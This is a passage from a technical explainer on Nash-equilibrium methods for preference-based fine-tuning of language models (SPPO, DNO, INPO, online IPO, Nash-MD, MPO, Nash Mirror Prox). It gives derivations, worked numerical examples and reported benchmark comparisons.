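$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\Big\{\sum_{s=1}^{t}P(\pi\succ\pi_s)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_1)\Big\}$$

This has the same form as the RLHF problem, so we already know the solution:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_1(y)\,\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t}P(y\succ\pi_s)\Big)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t)\big)$$

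The last expression is the multiplicative-weights update. Mirror descent with a KL penalty is therefore fictitious play with a softened best response, and it approaches fictitious play as η grows. Over the ten rounds in the table, the three responses would have won 5.50, 4.17 and 5.33 times in expectation. Fictitious play assigns all probability to y₁. Mirror descent, starting from a uniform policy, assigns the three responses 84%, 0% and 16% with η = 10, and 47%, 12% and 40% with η = 1.

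Because of this formula, the current policy π_t already contains the total score of every response, so the next update needs only π_t as an opponent. Fictitious play has no such shortcut, because a policy that always gives one response contains no information about how close the other responses' scores were.

### Keeping the old models, or something like them

Sampling from the average policy means keeping every past checkpoint. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a hundred checkpoints need 1.4 terabytes, and training has to keep loading them to generate opponents' responses. Munos and colleagues give these requirements as a reason to avoid fictitious play for language models. Computing each exact best response would also take a full training run. Fictitious play has worked at scale in the computer game StarCraft, where a neural-network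 version called fictitious self-play was one component of the system that reached Grandmaster level.

Nash-EMA, the second algorithm of Munos and colleagues, keeps one extra model instead of many. The opponent's parameters are an exponential moving average of the learner's:

$$\bar\theta_t=(1-\beta)\,\theta_t+\beta\,\bar\theta_{t-1}$$

With β = 0 the opponent is the current policy, and with β = 1 it stays at the initial one. Munos and colleagues tried values such as 0.999 and 0.9995 in runs of 10,000 updates. At 0.999, roughly the last 700 updates carry half the weight, so the earliest policies end up with almost no influence on the opponent, whereas fictitious play weights all past policies equally.

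The larger departure is that Nash-EMA averages parameters instead of policies. For example, suppose a policy has one parameter θ and chooses response A with probability σ(θ). Checkpoints with θ = 0 and θ = 4 choose A 50% and 98% of the time, so an even mixture of them chooses it 74% of the time, but the policy with the average parameter, θ = 2, chooses it 88% of the time. For checkpoints at 0 and 0.4, the mixture chooses A 54.9% of the time and the policy with the average parameter 55.0%. Parameter averaging is thus a decent approximation when the checkpoints are close together, which is how Munos and colleagues justify it, but it isn't guaranteed to be accurate when they are far apart. In their summarisation experiment, Nash-EMA lost to the best settings of Nash-MD.

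Another way to save memory is to store old responses instead of old models. In SPO, Swamy and colleagues keep a queue that typically holds the last 10 to 100 attempts, so a new attempt effectively plays against a mixture of recent policies. A developer who trains a language model on the same prompts in every iteration could keep a list of old responses for each prompt, but would have to build a new list for any new prompt.

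### Past versions as opponents in SPIN

When training consists of only three or four long iterations, it is practical to keep every checkpoint. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains in a few long iterations like this. It needs no preference oracle, because each training pair consists of a human-written response and a response from the previous policy, and the human response always counts as the winner. Training then applies the DPO loss, with the previous policy as reference. Once the model writes exactly as the humans do, its responses can't be distinguished from theirs, so the target is imitation of the dataset rather than a Nash policy of the preference game.

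Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, noticed that SPIN's official code differs from the published algorithm by drawing the losing responses from an even mixture of the last two policies. They made the number of past policies in the mixture a setting, the history length h. Setting h = 1 gives the published algorithm, h = 2 gives the official code, and unlimited h gives an opponent in the style of fictitious play. Their method, α-SPIN, also splits the KL penalty, with 95% of the weight on the previous policy and 5% on the base model. They trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on UltraChat conversations, using 50,000 examples in the first iteration and 100,000 in each later one. The table gives α-SPIN's average score on six standard benchmarks.

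| Iteration | Opponent: last policy (h = 1) | Opponent: last two policies (h = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.63 | 46.65 |
| 1 | 46.57 | 47.19 |
| 2 | 46.69 | 47.60 |

Training against only the last policy produced no real improvement, while training against the mixture gained about one point. Slightly over half of the final difference comes from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, where the last-policy setting scored 18.1 and the mixture setting scored 21.2. In iteration 0 the two settings are the same algorithm, since the only opponent is the base model, but their GSM8K scores still differed by 1.1 points. Chance could therefore account for a fair part of the gain.

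For fictitious play, Alami and colleagues show only charts of scores by category on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. Adding fictitious play to α-SPIN slightly improved writing, humanities and science and slightly worsened reasoning. The gains were larger when they added it to plain SPIN. They call the results promising, but the experiment barely distinguishes fictitious play from the two-policy mixture, because both use the same two checkpoints in iteration 2 and the full history contains more than two only from iteration 3. On the three-answer cycle, the average policy was still far from equilibrium after three or four rounds.

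More recent theory suggests that SPIN may not need the old checkpoints as opponents. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, recast SPIN as a game between the policy and a reward function trained to separate human responses from generated ones. Each policy update is a mirror-descent step from the previous policy, which carries the history forward as described above. They prove that the duality gap of the averaged policy and reward shrinks like 1/√K over K iterations, if the reward stays within fixed limits. SPIN's loss imposes no such limits. It also treats the human response as better even when the model's is equally good, which can push the implied reward to extremes. Their variant, SPIF, replaces the loss with a squared error that pulls the reward towards two fixed values.

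They compared the methods over three iterations and five random seeds, using 50,000 UltraChat examples. Averaging their four benchmark scores gives these results:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2 | 63.2 | 72.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.9 | 64.3 | 73.3 |
| SPIN | 64.8 | 64.5 | 73.4 |
| SPACE (a variant with a different contrastive loss) | 65.7 | 64.8 | 73.6 |
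| SPIF | 66.7 | 65.5 | 74.0 |

Plain SPIN performs indistinguishably here from ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which has no opponent. SPIF does better on all three models while generating its opponent's responses from the latest policy only, so the choice of loss mattered more in these tests than self-play itself. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical bound applies to the average of all the policies, whereas their experiments score only the last one.

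## How does a mirror-descent step become a training loss?

In self-play, a mirror-descent step specifies the next policy exactly. With r_t(y) again standing for the win rate of response y against the current policy, the step is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)=\frac{\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta r_t(y)}}{Z_t},\qquad Z_t=\sum_{y'}\pi_t(y')\,e^{\eta r_t(y')}$$

On the three-answer cycle, this step takes a few lines of arithmetic. But a language model's probabilities come from billions of shared parameters, so developers can't overwrite them one by one. Because they adjust the parameters by gradient descent, they need a loss that is minimised at π_{t+1} and that they can estimate from sampled responses. This is hard because the normaliser Z_t is a sum over all possible texts, and the win rate r_t(y) is an average over all possible opposing responses, while the oracle judges only one pair at a time.

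Taking logarithms separates the two:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}=\eta\,r_t(y)-\log Z_t$$

The left side is a difference between two log-probabilities, which a developer can compute for any response and any candidate policy. Training can therefore use regression, adjusting the policy until its log-ratio matches a target. The methods below differ in how they handle the two terms on the right.

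### A constant in place of the normaliser

SPPO, the method of Wu and colleagues, estimates the win rate and guesses the normaliser. For each prompt it samples five responses from the current policy, and a small preference model called PairRM compares every pair. A response's estimated win rate is its average over the five, counting the comparison with itself as a tie. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\eta\big(\hat r_t(y)-\tfrac12\big)\Big)^2$$

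which puts η/2 in place of log Z_t. With η = 1, a response that wins 60% of the time has a target of 0.1, so its probability should rise by about 10%. A response that wins half the time should keep its probability.

The policy's average win rate against itself is 1/2, so Jensen's inequality gives log Z_t ≥ η/2. Equality holds only when every response the policy gives has the same win rate, in which case the step leaves the policy unchanged. Otherwise, replacing log Z_t with η/2 gives an error of roughly η²/2 times the variance of the win rates, which is small when η is small.

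Wu and colleagues work out log Z_t in two extreme cases. If a coin flip decides the winner of each pair, every response wins about half its comparisons once there are many responses, and log Z_t approaches η/2. If the responses have a strict ranking, log Z_t approaches log((e^η − 1)/η). For η = 1 this is 0.54, close to η/2, but for η = 1,000, the value in their experiments, it is about 993. They chose η/2, or 500, to allow for intransitive preferences, and they suggest tuning the constant as an alternative.

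To see the effect of a wrong constant, suppose the policy gives two responses probability 1/2 each, and the first always beats the second. Their win rates against the policy are 0.75 and 0.25. With η = 1, the exact step raises the first response's probability to 62.2%, and the SPPO loss has its minimum at 61.9%. With η = 10, the exact step gives 99.3% and SPPO gives 96.2%. The SPPO target for the first response then corresponds to a probability of 609%, which no policy can meet, so the minimum is a compromise between the targets for the two responses.

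Wu and colleagues argue that the constant needn't be exact because it acts as a baseline, a number that policy-gradient methods subtract from the reward to reduce noise. This holds for the first gradient update of each iteration, when any constant gives the same expected gradient. As the policy moves away from the one that generated the data, the expected gradient starts to depend on the constant.

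### Differences between two responses

A second response removes the normaliser without any guess. Z_t is the same for every response to a prompt, so subtracting the equation for y′ from the equation for y cancels it:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y')}{\pi_t(y')}=\eta\,\big(r_t(y)-r_t(y')\big)$$

DPO relies on the same cancellation. REBEL, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies it to differences in reward. According to Wu and colleagues, REBEL with win rates as the reward fits the left side to the right side by squared error and otherwise resembles SPPO.

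*Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO; Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a cross-entropy loss instead. It divides both sides of the equation by η and applies the logistic function σ to each. The left side is then the prediction and the right side is the target, and cross-entropy is lowest when they match.

The equation holds for each pair separately, so the pairs can come from any policy, including a stronger model. A policy that satisfies it for every pair has the right ratio between any two probabilities, and since the probabilities sum to 1, that policy must be π_{t+1}. The sampling policy affects only coverage, i.e. how accurate the fit from a limited dataset is on the responses that matter. Rosset and colleagues conclude that it is best to sample from a policy close to π_{t+1}, and that π_t is about as good once one counts the computation needed to sample from π_{t+1}.

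Wu and colleagues' main objection to differencing concerns prompts with only one or two pairs. The loss constrains the gap between two log-ratios but not their level. If both responses become a thousand times less likely, the loss doesn't change, and the lost probability goes to texts that nobody sampled or judged. Wu and colleagues cite Pal and colleagues' observation that DPO mainly lowers the losing response's probability and barely changes the winning one's. SPPO constrains the level because it gives each response its own target, but this advantage depends on the guessed constant.

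### DNO in practice

DNO still needs win rates, which Rosset and colleagues consider unrealistic to know accurately. Their practical version, DNO-Prct, replaces the target with a fixed label of 1 for the better response. The loss then becomes the DPO loss with π_t as the reference policy, so the procedure is iterative DPO with particular rules for choosing pairs.

The label of 1 is a rough substitute for the original target. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so their difference is at most 1 and the original target is at most σ(1), or about 0.73. Rosset and colleagues justify the change by rescaling the rewards and keeping only pairs in which one response is clearly better. But the original loss is lowest at a finite gap, while the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows if the same response always wins the pair.

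In the paper's experiments, the current policy wrote five responses per prompt and OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo wrote a sixth. GPT-4-Turbo also scored all six on a six-point scale. To be the winner in a training pair, a response needed at least five points and a lead of two, or a lead of one if the model in training had written it. GPT-4-Turbo's own responses appeared in 57%, 39% and 78% of the new pairs in three successive iterations. Because the labels came from scores, the preferences among the six responses to a prompt could never form a cycle, although cycles were one of the paper's reasons for abandoning reward models.

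### INPO removes the win rates

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO), found a loss that needs neither the normaliser nor the win rates. In their game, each player also pays a KL penalty of weight τ for leaving the reference policy. The loss of a policy π in round t is therefore its negative win rate against π_t plus τ KL(π‖π_ref). (Zhang and colleagues write η for the inverse of the step size.) A mirror-descent step on this loss gives

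$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y)^{\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta r_t(y)}$$

With τ = 0 this is the update at the start of the section. With τ > 0, the step starts from a blend of the current and reference policies. To cancel the normaliser, Zhang and colleagues compare two responses through

$$h(y,y')=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')}-\eta\tau\log\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y')}-(1-\eta\tau)\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_t(y')}$$

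which measures how much more strongly π favours y over y′ than the blend does. At the target policy, h(y, y′) equals η(r_t(y) − r_t(y′)) for every pair, so π_{t+1} is the only minimiser of

$$L_t(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_t}\Big(h(y,y')-\eta\big(r_t(y)-r_t(y')\big)\Big)^2$$

This is still a regression on win rates. The next step is to ask the oracle once which response is better, call the winner y_w and the loser y_l, and minimise

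$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_t}\Big(h(y_w,y_l)-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big)^2$$

Every pair now has the same target, η/2. The two losses differ only by a term that doesn't depend on π, so they have the same minimiser.

As an example of the target for one pair, let η = 2 and τ = 1/6, so that ητ = 1/3, the value in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Suppose the winner's log-probability is 3 below the loser's under the reference policy and 1.5 below it under the current policy. The blend puts it (1/3)(3) + (2/3)(1.5) = 2 below. The target is for the new policy to favour the winner by η/2 = 1 more than the blend does, which puts its log-probability 1 below the loser's. The winner would go from 0.22 to 0.37 times as likely as the loser. If the oracle had picked the other response, the target gap would have been 3, making this response 0.05 times as likely as the other.

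η/2 is usually the wrong target for a single pair. Suppose y beats y′ 75% of the time, but their win rates against the policy as a whole are 55% and 50%. With η = 2, the exact step sets h = 2 × (0.55 − 0.50) = 0.1, whereas a single label gives a target of 1 or −1. The regression still works because h is the difference between one number for y and one for y′, so it can't fit each pair separately and each response's number has to suit all its comparisons.

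### Why both responses must come from the current policy

The proof makes this averaging precise. Let z be 1 if the oracle prefers y and −1 if it prefers y′. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of h, so the squared term in the last loss is also (h(y, y′) − ηz/2)². Expanding both losses shows that they agree, up to a constant, if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(y,y')\,(r_t(y)-r_t(y'))\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(y,y')\,z\big]$$

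We can write h(y, y′) = s(y) − s(y′), where s(y) collects the terms that involve y. On the right, averaging z over y′ with y fixed gives 2r_t(y) − 1, because y′ comes from π_t. The s(y) term therefore contributes half of E[s(y)(2r_t(y) − 1)], and by symmetry the s(y′) term contributes the other half. On the left, the matching terms give 2E[s(y)r_t(y)]. The cross terms give −2E[s(y)]E[r_t(y)], which equals −E[s(y)] because the average win rate is 1/2. Both sides are therefore E[s(y)(2r_t(y) − 1)].

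If both responses come from another policy μ, the same algebra produces win rates against μ, and the loss trains the policy to beat μ instead of itself. On the three-answer cycle, suppose the current policy gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ with probabilities 80%, 10% and 10%, but the pairs come from an old uniform policy. Every response wins half the time against the uniform policy, so with τ = 0 the current policy already minimises the loss and training changes nothing. The correct step with η = 1 raises y₂ to 11.2% and lowers y₃ to 8.9%. DNO's ideal loss would find this step from the same pairs, because its targets contain win rates against π_t.

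In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues departed from this condition. They sampled eight responses per prompt from the current policy and trained on the best against the worst. When using a preference model, they picked these two with a knockout tournament, which takes 11 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare all pairs. They also discarded a pair if the supposed best response lost the final comparison. Two random responses are often close in quality, and the conflicting labels on such pairs keep the fitted gaps small. Best-against-worst pairs have few such conflicts, so nearly all of them push the fitted gap towards the full η/2, and the equivalence no longer holds.

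### Online IPO and IPO-MD

INPO's loss has an older relative. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, minimises

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

on a fixed dataset. This is INPO's loss with η = 1/τ, the step size at which π_t drops out of h. If both responses in each pair came from a policy μ, the minimiser is the best response to μ, allowing for the KL penalty.

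Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, replace the fixed dataset with fresh pairs from the policy in training. They generate new pairs for each gradient update and don't differentiate through the sampling. In this online IPO, the gradient is zero only when

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi)/\tau}$$

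Such a policy is the best response to itself, so it is the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that online IPO's expected update has the same direction as the self-play update, which follows the gradient of the policy's penalised win rate against a frozen copy of itself. In practice, online IPO differs from self-play by adjusting the probabilities of both responses in a pair, which can make the gradient estimate less noisy.

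The equivalence concerns the direction of each update and doesn't prove that training converges. Because the data change with the policy, an update that lowers the loss on the current pairs may not lower it on later ones. Zhang and colleagues note that it is unclear whether policy-gradient training minimises this objective effectively. They do prove convergence for their own update, assuming exact win rates.

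Online DPO has no such equivalence. Suppose there are only two responses, the first is preferred to the second 75% of the time, the reference policy is uniform and τ = 1. At the equilibrium of the penalised game, the policy produces the first response 56% of the time, and online IPO reaches the same solution. Online DPO produces it 75% of the time, which is the RLHF solution under the Bradley–Terry model. Calandriello and colleagues prove that, with two responses, the online IPO and online DPO solutions coincide only if the preference is even.

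Their other method, IPO-MD, draws both responses from a mixture of the current and reference policies, proportional to π^(1−β) π_ref^β with β between 0 and 1. Setting β = 0 gives online IPO. For larger β, a policy that training no longer changes (a stationary point) is a best response to the mixture, and the mixture is the equilibrium of the game with penalty weight τ/(1−β). IPO-MD has the same stationary points as Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD but uses different updates to approach them. Sampling whole responses from the mixture would again require a sum over all texts, so Calandriello and colleagues mix the two models' next-token probabilities at each position, which gives a slightly different distribution.

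| Method | What training fits, and to what | Who generates the responses | What must be estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | One response's log-ratio to π_t, to η × (win rate − 1/2) | Current policy | Each response's win rate |
| REBEL, with win rates as reward | Difference between two log-ratios, to η × difference in win rates | Current policy | Both win rates |
| DNO, ideal version | The same difference divided by η, to the difference in win rates, both passed through σ | Any policy with good coverage | Both win rates |
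| DNO, practical version | The winner's lead in log-ratio, to a label of 1 (DPO loss) | Current policy and GPT-4-Turbo | Which response is clearly better |
| INPO | h(winner, loser), to η/2 | Current policy, for both responses | One label per pair |
| Online IPO | The winner's lead in log-ratio to π_ref, to 1/(2τ) | Policy in training, with new pairs for each update | One label or preference probability per pair |
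| IPO-MD | Same as online IPO | Mixture of the policy in training and π_ref | Same as online IPO |

### What the derivations assume

All these derivations describe the policy that minimises a loss. For SPPO, DNO and INPO, this policy is π_{t+1} only if the network can represent π_{t+1}. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so raising the probability of one response changes the probabilities of many others, and there may be no parameter setting that produces π_{t+1}. In that case, losses with the same ideal minimiser are minimised by different policies, depending on which responses they weight most. The convergence theorem for SPPO and the error bound for DNO both explicitly assume that the target is representable.

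Training must also reach the loss's minimum, which looks doubtful at the step sizes in the experiments. SPPO used η = 1,000, so a response with a 60% win rate should become e^100 times as likely, which is impossible if its probability is already above e^−100. INPO's best setting corresponds to η = 200 and a target of h = 100 for every pair. Dividing INPO's loss by η and dropping the constant leaves h²/η − h, and the second term dominates while h is far below 100. The loss then pushes each winner up and each loser down at a nearly constant rate, so the learning rate and the number of updates determine how far the policy moves, and η has little influence.

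The final assumption is full support, meaning that π_t gives every relevant response a positive probability and the loss covers them all. A language model formally satisfies the first part, because it gives every token some probability. A dataset with a few responses per prompt doesn't satisfy the second, so the probabilities of the other responses depend on how the network generalises. Sampling settings also affect whether the responses come from π_t. Wu and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 without cutting off unlikely tokens, so theirs did. Rosset and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, which yields a narrower distribution than the policy in their formulas.

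The regret argument for self-play needs an accurate step in every round. Rosset and colleagues bound the error of a single DNO step and expect such errors to add to the final gap, but they don't prove a bound for the whole run. They show that an exact step produces a policy that beats its predecessor with a win rate of at least 1/2 + KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t)/η. If the step is inaccurate, the win rate can fall below this bound. Even with exact steps, beating the previous policy doesn't guarantee progress towards the Nash policy, since preferences can be cyclic.

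## Does the final model reach the equilibrium, or only the average of all checkpoints?

With plain multiplicative weights, only the average of all checkpoints is guaranteed to approach a Nash policy. The final model can end up further from equilibrium than it started. Researchers have found two ways to make the final model converge. One adds a KL penalty to the game, which also moves the equilibrium towards the reference policy. The other bases each update on an estimate of the payoffs against the next policy.

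### The final policy can spiral outwards

Suppose the current policy on the three-answer cycle gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ with probabilities 50%, 25% and 25%. Against this policy, the three answers win 50%, 54.2% and 45.8% of the time. One multiplicative-weights step with η = 6 changes the probabilities to 49.2%, 31.6% and 19.2%. This raises KL(π*‖π), the divergence between the uniform Nash policy π* and the policy π being trained, from 0.057 to 0.072. The step makes y₃ less common because y₃ loses to y₁, which the old policy gave too often, but y₃ also beats y₂, which the same step makes more common.

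After ten steps, the policy gives the three responses probabilities of 26%, 5% and 69%. The divergence is 0.46, and y₁ beats the policy 60.6% of the time. The average of the starting policy and the ten later ones does much better. Its probabilities are 25%, 36% and 39%, and no response beats it more than 51.8% of the time.

The divergence can never fall in this game. From the formula for the update,

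$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1})=\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)+\log Z_t-\eta\,P(\pi^*\succ\pi_t)$$

where Z_t is the normaliser. No response wins more than half the time against π*, and π* wins exactly half the time against itself. If π* has full support, meaning that it gives every response a positive probability, every response must therefore win exactly half the time against it. So P(π* ≻ π_t) = 1/2. Jensen's inequality gives log Z_t ≥ η/2, as it did for SPPO's normaliser, so the divergence rises or stays the same. It stays the same only if π_t is already a Nash policy.

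A smaller step slows the drift but doesn't reverse it. Near the uniform policy, each step multiplies the deviation by about √(1 + η²/108), which is 1.15 for η = 6 and 1.00005 for η = 0.1. This argument holds only if π* has full support. If one response beats all the others, π* wins more than half the time against any other policy, so the last term can outweigh log Z_t, and the final policy converges.

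### A penalty that pulls the final policy inwards

Many algorithms for language models solve a different game, in which each player pays for leaving the reference policy:

$$P_\tau(\pi\succ\pi')=P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\rm ref})$$

The payoffs still add up to 1 with the penalty. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for using it that are unrelated to convergence. A preference model may be accurate only on responses like those of the reference policy, and a developer may want to stay near a policy known to be safe.

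The penalty also makes the equilibrium unique, whereas the original game may have many. To prove this, Munos and colleagues compare how the payoff gradients change between two candidate equilibria. The preference terms cancel because the game is antisymmetric, which leaves only −τ times a sum of KL divergences between the candidates. If both candidates are equilibria, this quantity must be at least zero, which is possible only if they are the same policy, denoted π*_τ.

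Ordinary mirror descent on this game is the INPO update, which starts each step from a blend of the current and reference policies. With τ = 0.05, η = 6 and a uniform reference policy, the first step moves the policy from 50%, 25% and 25% to 44.1%, 34.8% and 21.1%, and the divergence falls to 0.045.

Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, changes one thing. It measures win rates against the blend instead of the current policy:

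$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\tilde\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)\big),\qquad \tilde\pi_t(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y)^{\eta\tau}$$

The table shows the divergence from the uniform policy, which is the equilibrium for all three methods here because the reference policy is uniform too.

| Steps taken | Multiplicative weights | Mirror descent with the penalty | Nash-MD |
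|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| 1 | 0.072 | 0.045 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.094 | 0.038 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |

The pull must be strong enough for the step size. With τ = 0.01 and the same η = 6, both penalised methods spiral outwards near the equilibrium, and their deviation from it grows by roughly 9% or 10% per step.

### What Nash-MD guarantees

Munos and colleagues' proof shows why the blended opponent helps. The standard analysis of a mirror-descent step gives

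$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{t+1})\le(1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_t)+\eta\Big[\tfrac12-P_\tau(\pi^*_\tau\succ\tilde\pi_t)\Big]+2\eta^2$$

The bracket is never positive, because the equilibrium policy has a penalised win rate of at least 1/2 against any opponent. It takes this simple form because the policy at the centre of the step is also the opponent. What remains is a contraction by 1 − ητ and an error of 2η². With a constant step size, the bound levels off at 2η/τ. With η_t = 2/(τ(t+2)), it keeps falling:

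$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_T)\le\frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}$$

Under this bound, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 takes about 8,000 exact updates at τ = 0.1 and 800,000 at τ = 0.01. At that divergence, the probability of some set of responses could still differ from its equilibrium value by as much as 22 percentage points. An exact update also requires the win rate of every possible response, so these counts don't include the work of sampling comparisons.

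The bound doesn't depend on the number of responses or on how small the reference probabilities are. Munos and colleagues contrast this with MTPO, a method for multi-turn conversations that uses the ordinary penalised update. MTPO's last iterate also converges, but its speed depends on the reference policy's smallest positive probability, which is tiny for a language model.

### The penalty moves the target

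A larger τ speeds up convergence, but to a policy further from the Nash policy. Suppose the reference policy on the three-answer cycle gives the three responses 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. Its best rival beats it 61.7% of the time. The table shows the equilibrium of the penalised game and how well the best rival does against it without the penalty.

| τ | Equilibrium (y₁, y₂, y₃) | Best rival's win rate | Updates for a KL of 0.1 under Nash-MD's bound |
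|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63%, 30%, 7% | 59.4% | 8,000 |
| 0.05 | 45%, 42%, 13% | 55.3% | 32,000 |
| 0.01 | 34%, 37%, 29% | 50.8% | 800,000 |

At τ = 0.1 the algorithm converges quickly to a policy that is almost as easy to beat as the reference policy.

The definition of equilibrium gives a general limit on this loss. No rival has a penalised win rate above 1/2 against π*_τ, so for any rival π,

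$$P(\pi\succ\pi^*_\tau)\le\tfrac12+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})$$

A rival close to the reference policy can therefore gain little. A rival at a KL divergence of 10 from the reference policy can win at most 60% of the time against π*_τ when τ = 0.01, but when τ is 0.05 or more the limit is at least 100%, which guarantees nothing. π*_τ must also do at least as well as the reference policy in the penalised game, so its own divergence from the reference policy is at most 1/(2τ).

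Whether this is a defect depends on why the developer added the penalty. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, object that the penalised equilibrium doesn't reflect people's true preferences. But if the preference model is unreliable far from the reference policy, the Nash policy of the unpenalised game may exploit its mistakes.

### Moving the reference policy

Wang and colleagues' method, MPO, keeps the penalty but updates the reference policy. It solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. If π_n is the reference policy for one game, the solution satisfies

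$$\pi_{n+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_n(y)\,\exp\big(P(y\succ\pi_{n+1})/\tau\big)$$

This is the multiplicative-weights update with step size 1/τ, except that the win rates are against the new policy instead of the old one, which reverses the drift. Let Z be the normaliser, so π_n(y) = Z π_{n+1}(y) exp(−P(y ≻ π_{n+1})/τ). Summing over responses and applying Jensen's inequality now gives log Z ≤ 1/(2τ). Since π* wins at least half the time against π_{n+1}, the divergence from π* can't rise, even if π* lacks full support. On the three-answer cycle with 1/τ = 6, this step moves the policy from 50%, 25% and 25% to 45.8%, 32.1% and 22.1%, and lowers the divergence from 0.057 to 0.044.

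Optimisation theorists call this the proximal-point method. Because π_{n+1} appears on both sides of the formula, each step requires solving a game. Wang and colleagues solve it with magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2022. Each inner step maximises the payoff minus two penalties, one for distance from the current policy and one for distance from the reference policy, or "magnet". If η ≤ τ/L², where L measures how strongly payoffs respond to a change in policy, the divergence from the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ητ per step, which is called linear convergence.

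Wang and colleagues prove that the outer loop's solutions converge to a Nash policy of the original game, and that each solution is strictly closer to the set of Nash policies than the one before, unless the earlier one was already in the set. The theorem gives no rate for this convergence, so the linear rate applies only to the inner games. Each change of magnet also removes the penalty for leaving the original model, so MPO loses the protection that the reference policy provided.

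COMAL (Liu et al., 2024) also solves a penalised game and then recentres the penalty on the solution. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello et al., 2025) describes COMAL as a practical version of the proximal-point method for the unpenalised game, with a guarantee that holds in the limit.

### Extra-gradient steps

Solving a whole game for each step takes a lot of compute, but a rough guess at the next policy may be enough. An extra-gradient method takes a trial step, measures win rates against the trial policy, then uses those win rates to take the real step from the original policy. On the three-answer cycle with η = 6 and no penalty, the trial step is the multiplicative-weights step to 49.2%, 31.6% and 19.2%. The real step reaches 44.7%, 34.1% and 21.2%. Its divergence is 0.045, compared with 0.044 for the proximal-point step and 0.072 for the trial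 policy.

Mirror Prox is the mirror-descent version of this idea. *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to preferences as Nash Mirror Prox. Both the trial step and the real step penalise moving away from the current policy and the reference policy. Tiapkin and colleagues show that, for τ < 1/2, the divergence of the last iterate from the penalised equilibrium after K iterations is at most a constant times (1+2τ)^(−K)/τ. The rate doesn't depend on the number of responses.

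If the hidden constant is 1, reaching a divergence of 0.1 takes about 25 iterations at τ = 0.1 and 350 at τ = 0.01. With the same constant, the rate Tiapkin and colleagues list for magnetic mirror descent gives about 460 and 69,000 steps for those two values of τ. Nash-MD's bound gives 8,000 and 800,000.

Fast convergence at small τ also makes it possible to approximately solve the original game. The bias is at most τ times the rival's divergence from the reference policy, so a developer can set τ in proportion to the gap they will tolerate. Tiapkin and colleagues conclude that Nash Mirror Prox can bring the gap in the original game below ε in a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. The last iterate is then near a Nash policy because the penalty is tiny, but such a small penalty does little to keep the model near the reference policy.

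EGPO (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) also uses extra-gradient steps on the penalised game, with only one gradient update per step instead of a separate inner optimisation. Tiapkin and colleagues report that it converges linearly, but at a rate that gets worse as the number of possible responses grows. They also object that EGPO requires sampling uniformly from all possible responses, almost all of which would be gibberish for a language model.

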